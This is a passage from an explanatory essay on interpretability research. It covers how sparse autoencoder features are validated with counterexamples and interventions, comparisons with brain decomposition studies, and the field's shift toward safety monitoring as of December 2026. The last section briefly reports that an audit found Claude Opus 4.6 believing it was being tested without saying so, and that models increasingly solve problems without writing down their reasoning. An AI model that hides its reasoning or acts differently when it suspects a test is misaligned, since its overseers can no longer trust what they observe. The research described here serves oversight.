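Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated the problem for PCA, linear prediction and RSA, but it should also affect SAEs and voxel decomposition, because both minimize squared error. In this network, leaving out the simple feature would increase the error about ten times as much as leaving out the complex one. Likewise, the five visual components are the strongest patterns that people share, but they may not be the ones that matter most for how people use what they see.

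The same bias complicates checks for repeatability. In some comparisons, networks trained only on complex features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on simpler ones, even though the complex-feature networks had all learned exactly the same tasks. Selecting the features that recur most often could therefore favour simple features over important ones.

### Counterexamples to a label

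The retest of the food component checked its label against new images, and the preference for food disappeared for objects on a white background. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies the same idea to features that seem to respond to reasoning. A language model examines the words and passages that most activate a feature and suggests what pattern the feature follows. It then writes texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. These texts test whether the feature still responds. The model also paraphrases reasoning passages that activated the feature, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and style, which tests whether the response disappears.

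This is a much better test than the usual description score. Paulo and Belrose, for example, tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not, and the average score was 0.72. The description "logical reasoning" could score well for a feature that detects the word "therefore", because few of the inactive passages would contain logical reasoning unless they were chosen as near misses.

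Labels can also be too broad. Paulo and Belrose describe cases in which a feature for words that start with L stays inactive for "lion" because a separate "lion" feature activates instead. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would miss such exceptions. Checking for them takes little work in an AI model, whereas the food retest required scanning six people.

### Changing a feature

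The electrodes that provided evidence for the music component only recorded activity. In an AI model, researchers can also strengthen or remove a feature and observe the output.

These experiments show that a feature's direction affects the model's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the feature is one of the model's building blocks. Editing an attribute worked as well with a partly random SAE as with a fully trained one. With tens of thousands of directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, an experimenter can probably find a useful combination even if none of the individual directions means much.

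Ghosh and colleagues found something similar. They removed the features linked to one class of text and measured whether this affected only that class. The scores hardly differed between SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens, although for one kind of SAE the two shared only about 2 percent of their features. Features also differ in how much they can influence a model. A May 2026 study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. The closest equivalent in the brain would be the stimulation experiment that Norman-Haignere and colleagues proposed.

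A useful control for any intervention would be to make the same change with a partly random SAE. If the trained features changed the intended behaviour more precisely than the control's features did, that would be stronger evidence that they are the model's own.

### The state of the debate in December 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite evidence that SAEs do worse than probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of a concept.

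Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while the team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Monitors based on such translations already run in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

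The change partly reflects a judgment about SAEs, but Lindsey also gives urgent practical reasons for it, including recent misbehaviour by AI systems and models' growing ability to solve problems without writing down their reasoning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the main text-based method, the natural language autoencoder, in May. One language model turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The method has no fixed list of features to recover. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the method needs the same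 kinds of check. For example, researchers could train it twice and see whether the two versions describe the same activity in the same way.

Other researchers go further and doubt that networks need unmixing at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of mixed units. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. They estimated that about 90 percent had one main job and 7 percent had two related ones. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire also removed the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model and found that its prediction error increased by only 2.9 percent.

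This would fit the evidence for privileged axes in sensory networks, although de Varda and colleagues found a much weaker preference for particular axes in language models. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimates depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. Descriptions of neurons can be wrong in the same ways as descriptions of SAE features, so these neurons also need tests with counterexamples.

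People who still expect dictionaries to work have some evidence for their view. Many features recur, more of them recur with more data, and Gerasimov and colleagues showed that the stable ones carry most of the useful signal. TopK's near-perfect recovery in the simplest artificial test shows that an SAE can succeed when its assumptions fit the data. Anthropic is also still working on SAEs. A study in the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates* calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that averages activity over a whole turn of conversation.

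Peng, Movva and colleagues make a narrower case in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The brain studies support this distinction. A short localizer scan finds the face area more easily than any decomposition, just as a probe usually detects a known concept better than an SAE. Decomposition was most useful for music and food, where earlier contrasts had mostly failed, and researchers then tested both discoveries with stimuli that weren't used in the decomposition. An SAE feature that suggests something unexpected about a model deserves similar testing, starting with a second training run and text written to prove its label wrong.
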